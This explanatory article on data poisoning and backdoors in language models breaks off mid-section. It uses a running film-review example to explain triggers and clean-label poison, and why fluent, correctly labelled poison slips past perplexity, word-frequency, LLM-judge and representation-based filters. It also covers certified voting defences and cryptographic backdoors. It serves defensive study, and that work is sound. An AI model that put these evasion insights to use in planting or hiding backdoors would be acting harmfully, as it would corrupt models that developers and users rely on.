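# Why the most dangerous poisoned training data looks perfectly normal

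## How language models learn from data and how that data can be poisoned

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is given the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, determine the model's output. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts them until the model's predictions fit a large collection of example text. The model's output therefore reproduces regularities in that collection, including some that its developers never noticed. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by tampering with the training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.

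Developers train a model in several stages, each with its own data, and the stages differ enormously in how much data they use and who can access it.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model predicts the next token at each position in a document, and training adjusts its parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. No one has to label the data because the text already contains the correct answers, so pretraining can use much of the web.

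Most companies say little about what they train on, so the best figures come from the few developers who publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules about length, spam, repetition and language removed about 85% of these, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mix, which also includes academic papers, computer code and an encyclopedia, holds 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of its tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Reading the mix at one document per second, without breaks, would take more than 120 years.

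Newer corpora are larger and partly machine-generated. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens for the largest model and 22 trillion for four of the others. The data pipelines it describes generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Many developers now add a midtraining stage, in which the model keeps predicting the next token but on more carefully chosen material, such as worked problems and sample instructions.

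After these stages, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to do so from pairs of requests and good responses, typically counting only the model's errors on the response. The amount of data varies widely. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting more than ten million pairs in Chinese and English and keeping fewer than 100,000, for a smaller model pretrained on 2.8 trillion tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, about 2% of its pretraining total and far more than anyone could read. For Olmo 3, the developers took many of the requests from public datasets, including about 83,000 from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and had other models write the responses.

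The next stage is training on preferences. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers, describes the classic version. People compare responses, and their comparisons train a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict which response people would prefer. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the kind that scores well. A shortcut called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The comparisons don't need human judges either. In the preference data for Olmo 3's reasoning models, the "better" response simply came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the "worse" one from a model with 0.6 billion.

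In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the data are tasks, each with a way to score the result, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer or a second language model that grades an essay. The model writes its own attempts and learns from the scores. The sets of tasks are small. *K2-Horizon* reports 5,600 tasks for office work, 7,500 for reasoning and 15,000 for following instructions. The figures for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 show how steeply the amount of data falls from the first stage to the last.

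| Stage | One item of data | Amount in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A web page, paper or code file | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | A selected document, worked problem or sample instruction | About 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A request with a response | About 2.27 million examples |
| Preference training | A request with a better and a worse response | 200,000 pairs |
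| Reinforcement learning | A task with a means of scoring the result | Roughly 100,000 prompts |

Pretraining documents outnumber preference pairs by about 19,000 to one. A determined team could look at every preference pair, but for the pretraining corpus it has to rely on data filters, which are automatic checks that remove examples before training.

### Poison, backdoors and triggers

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data, either by inserting new samples or by modifying existing ones. Suppose a film website trains a model to sort reviews into positive and negative, using old reviews that are already labelled. Someone with an interest in one film, *The Glass Orchard*, slips extra reviews into the training data. The trained model sorts reviews of other films as well as it would have without them,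 but it marks any review that mentions *The Glass Orchard* as positive, however angry the reviewer was. A planted behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose is called a backdoor, and the condition, here a mention of the film, is called the trigger.

Poisoning need not involve a trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from attacks that alter only the training data and require no change to later inputs. A rival of the film website might just want its classifier to perform badly on every review. That kind of sabotage tends to be noticed because, as NIST points out, it lowers the usual performance scores. A backdoor barely changes them. If the website tests its classifier on a thousand reviews and two of them mention *The Glass Orchard*, the backdoor lowers the score by at most 0.2 percentage points,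 which is too little to prompt an investigation.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes triggers that are fixed changes to the text, such as an inserted word, from triggers that depend on a concept or some other property of the text as a whole. The film's title is close to the first kind, because a search for the words would find it. If the attacker had instead chosen "any review that complains about a sequel", searching for a single string would not find every such review. A trigger that consists of a topic, meaning or situation is called a semantic trigger.

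To measure how well a backdoor works, researchers use the attack success rate: the share of test inputs meeting the attacker's condition on which the planted behaviour appears. Suppose the website gathers 200 negative reviews that mention *The Glass Orchard* and the classifier calls 170 of them positive. The attack success rate is 85%. (Favourable reviews have to stay out of the count, since a sound classifier would call those positive as well.)

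Published success rates for poisoning attacks are hard to compare because studies measure success differently. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and reported the share of triggered outputs in which it switched. For another backdoor, which produced gibberish, they reported no such share and instead measured how much less predictable the output became. Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, made 300 attempts, each aimed at getting one chosen sentence misclassified, and reported the share that worked.

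Evaluating a backdoor takes more than measuring its success rate. Souly and colleagues also checked that their language-switching model behaved normally without the trigger and that it ignored strings similar to the trigger. In the film example, the second check would use reviews of another film with a similar name, such as *The Glass Garden*. A backdoor that also fires on those reviews is less precise, and users are more likely to come across it by accident.

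### What it means for poison to look normal

Early poisoned data looked abnormal. NIST traces backdoor poisoning to 2017 work on image classifiers, in which the attacker added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to the class the attacker wanted. In the first attacks on text, the attacker similarly inserted a rare word into a sentence and switched its label. Gan and colleagues observed that this leaves two clues, because the rare word makes the sentence read oddly and the switched label is plainly wrong.

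Defenders relied on such clues. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) examines a related attack, in which the victim receives a ready-made model with the backdoor already in its parameters, and reports success rates as high as 100%. The defence it outlines checks possible trigger words by their frequency and their relationship with one output class, which is sensible when the trigger is a rare word.

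Later attackers removed the clues, though often only some of them, and the literature is imprecise about which. Fendley and colleagues complain that researchers use "stealthiness" for several unrelated properties. To someone inspecting data, an example can look normal in three largely unrelated senses.

A poisoned example can have a correct label. A scathing review of *The Glass Orchard* that an attacker marks positive is dirty-label poison, meaning that its label or answer is wrong. A second person who labels the review afresh will disagree with the attacker's label. A warm review of the film marked positive is clean-label poison, and the second person will agree with its label. Many such reviews may still corrupt the classifier. If the title appears only alongside praise in the training data, the classifier learns to treat the title itself as evidence of praise, which can outweigh the complaints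 in a negative review. The effect is probably weaker than with dirty-label poison, since the warm words already account for the label, and NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples.

NIST's taxonomy calls an attack "clean-label" when the attacker does not control the labels, while Fendley and colleagues use the term when a human labeller would judge the label correct. The two definitions usually agree, but an attacker without control of the labels might still submit a sarcastic review that the website's staff mislabel, which would be clean-label only by NIST's definition. Fendley and colleagues' definition suits an auditor better, because an auditor can check a label but often cannot know who controlled it.

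Correctly labelled poison can still have suspicious wording. Suppose the attacker replaces the title as the trigger with a run of random letters, added to each warm review. Every label is still correct, so relabelling the reviews won't expose the poison. But the random letters raise the text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising it is to a language model, and a filter that drops surprising text may well catch the review. Fluent poison avoids this by reading as natural language, with no odd words or strings. Fluent text can still have the wrong label, however. The scathing review marked positive is good English, so a perplexity check would let it through.

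A text can also have the right label and read smoothly but still say something odd. For example, a well-written review marked positive might praise a film and then insist that everyone who mentions it must secretly love it, whatever they claim. Relabelling and perplexity are not much use here, but a human reader would notice the odd sentence. So might an LLM judge, a language model that a developer asks to read examples and flag suspicious ones. If the review said only that the writer liked the photography and cried at the end, neither would find anything odd in it.

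In a chatbot's fine-tuning data, the response takes the place of the label, so the data are clean in this sense when the responses are correct. Pretraining text has no labels to check, so someone inspecting web documents can judge only their wording and meaning.

The plain, warm review of *The Glass Orchard* passes all of these inspections. A fan club acting in good faith could have sent in the same review, word for word. The two reviews would differ only in who sent them and why, so it matters who can access the data at each stage.

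An outsider can reach pretraining by putting text on the web for crawlers to collect, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out, but can reach later stages only indirectly, for instance when developers use public datasets of users' requests. A data supplier can reach any stage that uses its data. Contractors may supply examples for fine-tuning, for instance, and suppliers provided some of the reasoning tasks for K2-Horizon's reinforcement learning. An employee with the right permissions can reach every stage, and may be able to alter the labels, the training code and the model's parameters as well as the data.

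An auditor who has only the text cannot tell whether a fan club or an attacker wrote it. Telling them apart would require evidence from outside the text.

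## What data filters measure and what they assume

A data filter works only from the examples. It scores each one and removes those whose scores pass a threshold. The filters in common use score measurable properties, such as how surprising the wording is or how often a word occurs, rather than malice. They catch poison only when it differs from clean data in the property being scored.

A filter's true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags. Because poison is usually rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can flag more clean examples than poisoned ones. Suppose the film website has 10,000 reviews, including 100 poisoned ones, and uses a filter with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The filter flags 80 poisoned reviews and 495 clean ones, so about six in seven of the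 flagged reviews are clean.

### Perplexity and out-of-place words

A perplexity filter scores each text by its perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens, the formula is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula multiplies these probabilities, takes the *n*th root and inverts it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

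If each word is one token, a model might give the five words of "I cried at the end" probabilities of 0.05, 0.01, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The product is 0.00002 and the perplexity is 8.7. If a stray word changes the sentence to "I cried at the gasket end", the model might give "gasket" a probability of 0.00001 and lower the probability of "end" to 0.01, because few sentences contain "gasket end". The perplexity would rise to 76, and a filter with a threshold of 50 would remove the sentence.

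An unlikely token raises perplexity much less in a long text than in a short one, because perplexity is an average over all the tokens. If a review of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 20 and someone adds one token with a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity rises only to about 21.8. Many honest reviews have a higher perplexity than that.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, avoid this dilution by scoring each word separately. Their method computes the perplexity of the whole sentence, deletes one word, computes the perplexity again and records the drop:

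$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

Here *p*₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and *p*ᵢ is its perplexity without word *i*. In the example, deleting "gasket" lowers the perplexity from 76 to 8.7, so the word's score is about 68. Deleting "cried" would leave the perplexity high because "gasket" would still be there. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. The defender uses clean data to choose a threshold that barely reduces the classifier's accuracy.

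Qi and colleagues designed ONION mainly to clean the inputs of a model that may already contain a backdoor. Across three datasets and five attacks, it lowered the attack success rate by as much as 56 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy by about one point. In one attack on a film-review classifier, ONION missed the trigger word in 222 of 912 test sentences, and the attack succeeded on all 222. It deleted the trigger from the other 690, and the attack succeeded on only 18% of those. ONION also deleted some harmless words, mostly rare ones. For example, it deleted both the trigger and the word "screen" from a sentence about an actor's move from "little screen to big", with no effect on the classification.

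ONION can also clean training data, but its results there depended heavily on the trigger. It cut the attack success rate on film reviews by 87 points when the trigger was a rare word, but by only 3 points when the trigger was an inserted sentence. ONION deletes individual words and keeps the rest of the example, so parts of the inserted sentence survived and the model learned those as the trigger. The words in a grammatical sentence are also fairly predictable from context, which probably kept their individual scores low.

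An independent test was less favourable. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, applied ONION to film reviews with a single rare word as the trigger. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 28%, but accuracy on clean reviews also fell, from 95.3% to 59.5%. Guessing would score around 50% on a task with two labels, so the filter had evidently deleted many of the words that expressed the sentiment. Gupta and Krishna attribute the difference in results to Qi and colleagues' use of triggers of more than one word, which are easier to disrupt. This can't fully explain the difference, because Qi and colleagues also inserted only one trigger word into each film-review sentence. A badly set threshold seems at least as likely an explanation.

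Gupta and Krishna also ranked whole training sentences by perplexity. Only 3 of the 100 sentences with the highest perplexity were poisoned, and a reader would have had to inspect about 20,000 of the roughly 60,000 sentences to find 80% of the poisoned ones. Unpoisoned film reviews evidently contain many sentences that a language model predicts less well than a normal sentence with one odd word in it.

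A perplexity filter detects improbable text, whether or not that text harms the model. Slang, typos, foreign names and unusual jokes all raise perplexity, but most of them do no damage. Lowering the threshold would only remove more of this unusual writing, without catching poison as ordinary as the warm reviews of *The Glass Orchard*.

### Word frequencies and links to labels

A word-frequency filter compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset that the developer trusts. For each word, it divides the count in the suspect data by the count in the reference data, then flags examples containing words with high ratios. If "the" occurs 50,000 times in the suspect data and 48,000 times in the reference data, its ratio is 1.04. If the filter counts missing words as occurring once to avoid dividing by zero, a trigger that occurs 400 times in the suspect data and never in the reference data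 gets a ratio of 400.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on fine-tuning data for chatbots. They set its threshold so that it flagged 5% of a separate clean dataset, then ran it on a published backdoor dataset whose poisoned examples contained a fixed, unusual string. The filter flagged all of the poisoned examples and none of the clean ones. On a different poisoned dataset, about Israeli dishes, a version of the filter tuned to the attack caught nothing.

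The filter works when the attacker repeats a word that honest writers rarely use. It also requires reference data that is clean and similar to the suspect data. The title of a newly released film would have a high ratio even without an attack, because the older reference data could not contain it.

Other filters examine how words relate to labels. *WeDef* (2022) describes BFClass, which uses a language model to find words that look like replacements or insertions, then keeps those that occur mainly with one label. It also describes a test that inserts a candidate word into 100 harmless examples and treats the word as a trigger if the trained model then misclassifies more than 90% of them. This test improves on perplexity and word counts by measuring an effect on the model, but it tries only single words, so it would miss most semantic triggers.

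### Quality classifiers and LLM judges

Developers run some filters for reasons that have little to do with attackers. A quality classifier is a small model that scores how closely a document resembles writing the developer considers good, such as textbook prose. A safety classifier scores documents for hateful, sexual or dangerous content. According to *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), many publicly documented training pipelines combine the two.

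Such filters probably stop some poison by accident. A poisoned example has no effect if a quality classifier discards it, and according to the same study, earlier researchers mostly put their poison straight into the training set. Their success rates may therefore overstate what an attacker would achieve against a developer who selects data strictly. But the filters stop only poison that is badly written or openly harmful. A well-written, inoffensive example scores high on both classifiers, so selecting for quality favours it over unpoisoned text that is less well written.

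An LLM judge can look for a much wider range of problems, because the developer describes in ordinary language what it should flag. Draganov and colleagues tested two versions of such a judge. The basic version read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and then removed examples that matched them. The "oracle" version received a full description of the attack, which no real defender would have. The basic judge flagged all the examples with the inserted string, along with 6% of the others. Not all of that 6% were false alarms, since some showed bad behaviour without containing the string. But the basic judge also flagged 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset. At that rate, it would raise about 177,000 false alarms on the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples of Olmo 3.

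The oracle judge caught every poisoned example in the dataset about Israeli dishes, where the word-frequency filter had caught none. It was also tested on reconstructions of two attacks that hide a code in answers to multiple-choice questions. Given the attack's description and codebook, the judge removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones in each case. These results show what a judge can do once someone has worked out the attack, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle an attack that nobody has identified yet.

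*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a harder case, in which the poison consisted of ordinary questions and answers on a particular topic. An LLM judge rated each pair on whether it suited the task, answered the question, was safe and respected confidentiality. Several anomaly detectors scored the same pairs by how far each lay from the bulk of the data. Most combinations of filter and input found no poison. The best result came from an anomaly detector with an F1 score of 0.378, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that are poison. Even that detector missed more than half of the poison.

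The judge failed because it rated each pair separately, and each pair was decent training data on its own. The harm came from the examples' combined effect. Similarly, a judge that reads reviews one at a time cannot detect that *The Glass Orchard* appears only alongside praise.

### Outliers in a model's internal representations

The filters so far examine the text itself, but others examine what happens inside a neural network when it processes the text. Each layer of the network turns the input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar lists. In their survey, Goldblum and colleagues explain that defenders moved to representations because distances between raw inputs mean little in text and images. "I loved it" and "I loathed it" differ by a few letters, but a trained sentiment classifier represents them very differently.

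*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that starts by training a classifier on the suspect data, poison included. The method collects each example's representation from the last hidden layer, groups the examples by label, reduces each representation to ten numbers and divide each label's examples into two clusters. The idea is that a poisoned example and an honest one can get the same label for different reasons. For example, the network labels an honest review negative because of its complaints, but labels a poisoned review negative because of the trigger, even though it also detects the review's praise.

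In a test on film reviews, Chen and colleagues added a signature to positive reviews and labeled them negative, until the poison made up 10% of the negative class. Clustering separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones without error. One cluster held 4,798 reviews and the other 479, and the typical words of the smaller cluster included "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews. On images of handwritten digits, the method sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when the researchers clustered the raw images.

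The clustering step always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues got the best results by removing a cluster, training a new model without it and having that model label the removed examples. If the new labels mostly disagree with the old ones, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned. But this test detects wrong labels, so with clean-label poison the new model would agree with the old labels and the defender would put the cluster back. The clusters may also fail to separate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean representations overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel.

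Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train a model on the suspect data and group the representations by label. For each label, they subtract the average representation and find the direction along which the examples vary most. An example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. They then remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain the model.

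Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with a given label. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, and let σ² be an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The two groups are separable if

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

"Separable" here means that some threshold flags more than 1 − ε of the poison and less than ε of the clean data. More than half of the flagged examples are therefore poison.

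The poisoned share ε appears in the condition because a small group barely affects the overall spread. The poison adds roughly ε times the squared gap between the averages to the variation along the line that joins them. A smaller share therefore needs a larger gap for that direction to stand out against the clean data's own variation. Because the gap is squared, the gap that the guarantee requires grows in proportion to 1/√ε as the share shrinks.

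| Poisoned share of the label | Required gap between the averages |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ |
| 0.1% | 77.5σ |
| 0.01% | 245σ |

Each hundredfold fall in the share makes the required gap ten times as large. This is a problem for large datasets because Souly and colleagues found that their attacks' success depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents. As a corpus grows, the same number of documents becomes a smaller share without necessarily becoming less effective. Pretraining text also has no labels to sort it by. If a corpus the size of Olmo 3's is treated as one group and contains 500 poisoned documents, the guarantee would require a gap of about 6,800σ.

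The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may also work when the gap is smaller than it requires. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, and their proof relies on an inequality that holds for almost any distribution. Real representations may be easier to separate. The table therefore shows how quickly the guarantee disappears, but the filter's actual performance has to be measured by experiment.

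The filter did well in its original experiments, which used small photographs in ten classes. The researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger to a class of 5,000. In nine of the sixteen runs in the main results, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but after retraining, the share of triggered images that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted fell from 74% to 2%. A filter can therefore miss some of the poison and still work, if too little remains to plant the backdoor. The poisoned images were a large share of the class in these experiments, however, and attackers can manage with less. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of computer code, reports attack success rates of 100% with 1% of the data poisoned.

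Later tests gave mixed results, which did not consistently depend on whether the labels were correct. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned training images that are correctly labelled and do not show the trigger. The researchers ran the spectral signatures filter on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and told it which class to examine. It flagged 135 images in each set. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones, but in most of the sets the filter caught none. The poisoned images must have looked more typical of their class than many of the clean ones.

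Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, found nearly the opposite with a different kind of clean-label attack, whose training images did contain the trigger. They measured the model's accuracy on triggered images, so higher is better for the defender. When 5% of the data was poisoned but correctly labelled, filtering with spectral signatures raised accuracy from 42% to 86%, about the normal level. When the poisoned 5% was mislabelled, accuracy stayed near 13%. Activation clustering did little in either case. The comparison comes from researchers presenting a rival method, but it shows that correct labels alone don't hide poison from a filter that examines representations.

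An isolation forest is a more general outlier detector. It picks one of the numbers in the representation at random, splits the examples at a random value and repeats until each example stands alone. An unusual example tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so a low average number of splits marks it as suspicious. The method works only if the poison is both rare and different from the other examples. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks that evaded anomaly detectors with poisoned inputs that lay close to one another, so that none looked isolated.

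These filters depend on which network supplies the representations. Activation clustering, from Chen and colleagues, and spectral signatures, from Tran and colleagues, originally used the model trained on the poison, because training amplifies whatever distinguishes the trigger. Draganov and colleagues ran both methods and an isolation forest on representations from a ready-made model that had never seen the poisoned data. Such representations reflect a text's general meaning, not what another model would learn from it. The Draganov team's poison, which carried a hidden trait, got past all three filters, but this is weak evidence of how the original versions would have done.

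Newer filters can be much better than older ones, at least for some kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for images with captions that compares rankings across several features instead of relying on one score. It caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 poisoned datasets, while three older filters averaged 47%, 37% and 7%. Its false positive rate reached 16% on one dataset and 10% on another. Those rates are high, but a developer with plenty of data might accept losing that much clean data.

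### Why every filter needs an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the failures all come from defenders' usual assumption that poison is a set of outliers in otherwise normal data. But a backdoor trigger is a feature that predicts a label, and clean datasets contain many such features.

Their two demonstrations use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged, so the pictures were somewhat realistic and the labels were all correct. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model towards answering "cat". In the second, they did not change the training data. Because of the way tennis balls appear in ImageNet, adding a small tennis ball to an unrelated picture was enough to make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball", so the ball worked as a trigger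 even though nobody had planted it.

The film website has the same problem with *The Glass Orchard*. If honest critics and an attacker could have produced the same dataset, any filter that uses only the dataset will either flag honest reviews or pass the attacker's. To do better, the defender has to assume something about how honest data look or how attackers behave.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), researchers searched ordinary models for features that work as triggers, then tested whether activation clustering could distinguish sets containing images with those triggers from clean sets. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones.

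The argument rules out a filter that works against every backdoor without relying on any knowledge of what natural data looks like. It does not show that filters are useless or that all triggers resemble natural features. A run of random letters that always accompanies praise, for example, has no plausible innocent explanation, and a perplexity filter relies on that kind of knowledge about language. An attacker who can guess the defender's assumption can try to violate it, and Khaddaj and colleagues show how for the existing families of defence. Poisoned examples need not form a separate cluster, and a trigger need not be small. Some defences assume that poisoned examples do not help a model with clean data, but that assumption can fail when the examples are correctly labelled.

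They then propose an assumption of their own, which concerns the effect of the poison and not its appearance: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by counting. For a feature φ, let *g*(*k*) be the average performance on examples with that feature, for models whose training data included exactly *k* other examples with it. The strength at *k* is the improvement that one more example brings:

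$$s_\varphi(k) = g_\varphi(k+1) - g_\varphi(k)$$

A successful backdoor should be strong in this sense. A model trained without any poison does not respond to the trigger, so *g* starts low. A model trained on all of the poison does, so *g* ends high and must rise steeply somewhere in between. But the actual assumption is that the trigger is stronger than every natural feature that occurs equally often, and this reasoning doesn't prove that. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's own, so a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's feature first. This reply makes sense for someone who wants a reliable model, but an investigator looking for tampering would still care whether a feature was natural or planted.

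Plain, correctly labelled poison also fits the definition less well. Because the praise in a warm review already accounts for its label, *g* starts high and has less room to rise. This mattered little in the researchers' image experiments, where the assumption held in seven of eight settings, including all four with correct labels. In the eighth, there was so much mislabelled poison that one more example made no difference, and training on smaller samples of the data solved the problem.

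To estimate the strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small models per setting, each on a random part of the dataset. They worked out how much each training example affected the models' output on every other example, then searched for a group whose members strongly reinforced one another. After they removed the most suspicious 10% of the data (20% in one setting), new models correctly classified between 83% and 85% of triggered images in all eight settings. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 to 3 points. The experiments show that a defender can find even correctly labelled poison by measuring its effect, at least in small image datasets. Training 100,000 versions of a large language model is impractical, so a comparable method for text would need to estimate the same effects with far less computation.

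### Certified defences by partition and vote

A developer can also try to limit the damage that poisoned examples do instead of trying to find them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and has the classifiers vote. Each example belongs to only one part, so an attacker who inserts one example can change at most one vote.

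Suppose that 50 classifiers judge a review of *The Glass Orchard*, and that 36 vote negative and 14 positive. Ten poisoned examples can switch at most ten votes, which would leave 26 against 24, while eleven could produce a tie. The verdict therefore stays negative after any ten examples are inserted, regardless of what they say, whether their labels are correct or how natural they look. Such a guarantee is called a certificate, and it applies to a single prediction.

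The strength of the certificates varies with the task. For at least half of the test images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify the answer against more than 500 inserted images. For small colour photographs, the number was nine. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, later raised the share of predictions they could certify, but by less than five percentage points.

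Khaddaj and colleagues explain why the approach does worse on harder tasks. It works best when every feature the model needs occurs in many examples, so that each part of the data contains enough of them. In realistic datasets, many useful features are rare, so splitting the data leaves most of the classifiers without them. This lowers accuracy and makes the votes closer.

Gupta and Krishna measured the trade-off on film reviews. They reported ordinary attack success rates and not certificates.

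| Defence | Accuracy on clean reviews | Attack success rate, wrong labels | Attack success rate, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Vote of 5 classifiers | About 94% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| Vote of 100 classifiers | About 88% | 16.8% | 16.9% |

The defence worked equally well whether or not the labels were correct, as one would expect from a method that never inspects the examples. But it lowered accuracy by more than seven points and required a lot of computing. One classifier took an hour and a half to train, and a set of twenty took more than thirteen hours.

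*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers backdoors only if the trigger would have no effect on a model trained on clean data. The guarantee certifies only that the poison did not change the answer, so if a trigger such as a tennis ball fools a model trained on clean data, it can fool the voting models too.

Scaling this up to large language models looks very expensive. A developer would need more than 500 models, each trained separately on less than 0.2% of the data, to certify even a unanimous vote against 250 poisoned documents, one of the amounts Souly and colleagues tested. It is also less clear how models should vote on a free-form answer than on whether a review is positive.

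### Backdoors planted by whoever controls training

Some theoretical results on undetectable backdoors concern a more powerful attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key make the model misclassify almost any input by changing the input slightly. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

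Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can plant a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers used in training, for instance to set the model's initial parameters. This works even if someone else verifies that the training followed the prescribed procedure. The attacker does not need to poison the data, so data filters are irrelevant to this attack. For the same reason, the result does not show that poisoned data can hide a backdoor equally well.

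Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that one large class of poisoning attacks cannot hide the trigger from a defender who has enough labelled examples. In this class, the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to train a model to obey the rule, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises the trigger. If the rule is too complicated to learn from examples, the attacker's model cannot learn it, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and defeated the defender's reconstruction.

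The proof covers the usual dirty-label attacks, but not poison whose text the attacker has optimised using the secret rule, because information about the rule then reaches the model through the inputs as well as the labels. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger, not discovering that one exists. The defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of inputs already sorted by whether they set off the backdoor. Kaneko expects such examples to come from adversarial testing or incident investigations. An auditor who inspects a dataset before training has neither the trained model nor the sorted inputs.

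## Poisoned examples with correct labels

The most common check on a labelled dataset compares each label with its text. A developer might have staff relabel a sample of the reviews, or run a classifier over all of them, and then look into the disagreements. This catches a scathing review of *The Glass Orchard* marked positive, but not a warm one marked positive, because that label is correct and relabelling only confirms it.

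### How correct labels can teach something false

Real viewers are divided about *The Glass Orchard*. If every training review that mentions the film is warm, the reviews together are misleading even though each one is labeled correctly. The classifier can then learn to treat the title itself as a sign of praise.

A very simple classifier shows how this leads to errors. It computes the probability *p* that a review is positive as

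$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+w)}}$$

where *s* is the combined score of all the other words and *w* is the weight of the title, which starts at zero. A complaint with a score of −2 has a 12% chance of being positive. If training has raised *w* to 3, the same complaint about *The Glass Orchard* gets 73%, and the classifier calls it positive.

By the same formula, this kind of poison can be much weaker than the mislabelled kind. Each positive-labelled review that mentions the title raises *w* in proportion to 1 − *p*, the classifier's remaining error. If the classifier already gives a warm review a probability of 0.95, the error is 0.05. A scathing review marked positive might start at 0.05, so its error is 0.95 and it raises *w* 19 times as much. The ratio depends on the numbers chosen, and a real network learns about all its words at once.

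### The early attacks on text

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) hid a different clue, the trigger phrase. If the website's staff notice that its classifier labels every review of one film positive, they can search the training data for the trigger, which is the film's title. The researchers therefore constructed poisoned examples that shared no words with the trigger phrase but had a similar effect on training to examples that contained it.

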